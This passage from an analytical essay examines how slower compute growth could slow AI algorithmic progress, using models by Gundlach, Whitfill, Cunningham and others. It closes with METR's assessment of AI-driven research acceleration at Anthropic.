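compute saved ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

C is the compute the old method would need. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If b is the larger slope, the saving keeps growing as long as developers keep training larger models.

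The switch to the Chinchilla rule also matters more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published scaling laws that the old and new rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones. The table extrapolates all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers take as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Innovation | Compute saved | Share of the gain on a log scale |
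|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360-fold. The first two rows, whose effects depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the gain. Some of that share would remain even if compute had never grown, because a Transformer also beats an LSTM in small runs. According to the paper, a decade of algorithmic progress might yield only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law. On a log scale, 20-fold is 37 percent of 3,360-fold, and the other 63 percent came from using the new methods in larger runs.

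The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of steady progress. The paper gives the example of a series of sparse Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63 percent trend while holding compute constant would project gains that no developer could get.

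The evidence for these figures is weaker than their precision suggests. A model with 29 million parameters takes about 10^17 FLOP to train under the Chinchilla rule, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Nobody knows which developers followed the older rule before Chinchilla. The experiments did not test data quality, and the study does not cover reasoning training. One design change accounts for most of the gain, so the result is weak evidence about whether the next important method will depend on scale.

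*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts the finding but questions what it implies for a slowdown. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do. Gundlach and colleagues' data can't test this, because compute grew throughout the period they cover.

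### A model of slower compute growth

Compute can also limit algorithmic progress through research itself. Whitfill and colleagues start from a standard economic model of how new ideas arise:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The better the algorithms already are, the harder it is to improve them by another 10 percent, so constant E would mean slower and slower progress. More experiments offset this. The growth rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that

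growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with growth measured in logarithms. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as the compute for experiments grows. If training and experiments get fixed shares of total compute, halving its growth halves the growth of both factors in effective compute. The model assumes that time horizon rises as a power of effective compute, so its growth halves too. The algorithms take time to adjust to slower compute growth, but Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at only months.

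With OpenAI's spending projections, the delay for month-long tasks grows from four years to seven if the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish, and there is some sign of this in the data. In a version of the model that allows for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

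The weakest part of the argument is the causal link from experiments to algorithms, an assumption that the paper calls plausible and contestable. Time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but any two steady exponential trends have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The tests on Llama and Qwen models support only the argument's other link, from training compute to time horizon.

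Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model that includes human researchers, with an exponent of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experimental compute. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If a shortage of money caused the compute slowdown, hiring would probably slow as well, and the figure would return towards 50 percent. The model leaves out AI systems that do research, so its forecasts apply only until such systems can keep algorithms improving without more compute.

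### One slowdown, two forecasts

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. Compute growth then slows to 2.2-fold a year, which is half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. One forecaster treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, and another uses Whitfill and colleagues' model. Both assume that time horizon depends only on effective compute, and both start from its historical doubling time of seven months.

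| | Before the slowdown | After, independent trends | After, coupled trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per year | 5× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 3.5× | 3.5× | 1.9× |
| Effective compute, per year | 17.5× | 7.8× | 4.2× |
| Doubling time of time horizon | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| Time for a 100-fold longer horizon | 3.9 years | 5.4 years | 7.8 years |

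The forecasts differ by more than two years, although they assume the same past and the same future compute. The difference is larger when algorithms have been improving faster. With tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the independent forecast gives a doubling time of 8.8 months, while the coupled forecast stays at 14 months.

Scale dependence alone would have a similar effect. If research continued at its old pace but 63 percent of its benefit still came from larger runs, the doubling time would be about 12 months. This estimate is rough because the 63 percent figure comes from pretraining methods developed before 2024.

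### Can AI researchers replace compute?

More research labour could offset some of the slowdown. Under Whitfill and colleagues' exponents, algorithms would keep improving at their old rate if effective labour grew by an extra factor of 1.5 every year. Making up for slower growth in training compute as well would take an extra factor of about 5 a year. These factors become 1.9 and 9 with Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and the same λ/β. Hiring could hardly supply the larger factors, but AI systems might, at least for a time.

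These figures assume Cobb-Douglas production, in which more labour can always make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two are 2.58 and roughly zero. If AI made labour ten times as productive while the compute for experiments stayed the same, research effort would rise about fivefold with an elasticity of 2.58 and a weight of 0.55 on labour. It would not rise at all with an elasticity of zero, provided neither input was in surplus to begin with.

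The estimates conflict because the first counts raw computation and the second counts near-frontier experiments, which need more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support the second measure. An LSTM and a Transformer differ much less in small runs than in large ones, so a lab limited to small experiments might overlook an important method. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference in slope using models with under 30 million parameters, so researchers can learn something about large runs by comparing slopes in small ones, although it helps to know in advance which method to test.

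Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets and measure the results. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When chips are scarce, running these models leaves fewer chips for experiments. AI labour can therefore grow much faster than the supply of compute only if models become more capable, need less compute to run, or use chips diverted from other work.

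The returns to more AI labour can also fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

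### When the feedback sustains itself

AI can improve AI research without causing runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of compute stayed fixed. It would if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raised the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent, counting both the effect of existing methods on later research and the help from more capable AI. Below that threshold, each round of improvement still helps the next, but growth slows.

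In one rough estimate, research effort grows threefold a year, or 110 percent in logarithmic terms. Algorithms improve at the same rate, which adds about 7 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate's measure of capability. For AI to replace the growth in people and compute, those 7 points would have to raise research effort by the same 110 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

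When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the observed gain was about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

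The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. The index has recently risen about 14 points a year. If better algorithms accounted for all of that rise, the threshold would be only 8 percent, and the reported 9 percent increase in research effort per point would exceed it. This is an extreme case because training compute also grew, but it shows that the calculation can't determine whether the feedback is already self-sustaining.

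Even feedback above the threshold can be temporary. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, total efficiency almost doubles and then stops rising until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs.

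Scale dependence can stop the feedback in a similar way. In an extreme case from the paper's appendix,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A reaches T, further improvements add nothing until developers can afford larger runs. AI could then make research much faster without making models much better. Revenue might remove this limit, since more capable models earn money that can buy compute, but construction would then set the pace.

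In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8 percent.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the closest look so far at this feedback inside a frontier lab. A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

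According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

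Anthropic said that its extensive redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore check the speed-up better than its cause. The timing is also uncertain, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

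If AI did cause the speed-up, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of the growth in capability comes from training compute, so if that part doesn't accelerate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, so labour has to increase by more than the pace does. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model, tripling the pace with labour alone takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the productivity gain to tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, though such self-reports tend to be too high.

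On this reading, research labour was scarce at Anthropic and the compute for experiments was not a strict limit. If compute had been a strict limit, extra labour could not have raised the pace at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, this judgment covers the next year.

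Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers more compute, which leads to a different conclusion about compute scarcity. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times as much of each if they grow together. In the second case, research compute supplies almost half of the gain, so a shortage would slow progress considerably. Tadepalli sees this as an argument for regulations that restrict research compute.

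*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes, suggests that the acceleration may have little to do with AI researchers. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have later got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training. This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, and METR's lower estimate for all developers, where the trend already includes OpenAI's earlier gain.

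But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company expanded reasoning training well after introducing it, which is possible but hard to check from public data. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration, and credits AI mainly for the later progress.

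If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came from a new training method and is weak evidence about whether labour can replace compute. Even if METR or Tadepalli is right, the speed-up happened while compute was plentiful by past standards and Anthropic's spending on it was growing about fourfold a year. Nobody has yet observed how fast AI researchers improve algorithms when the compute for their experiments stops growing.
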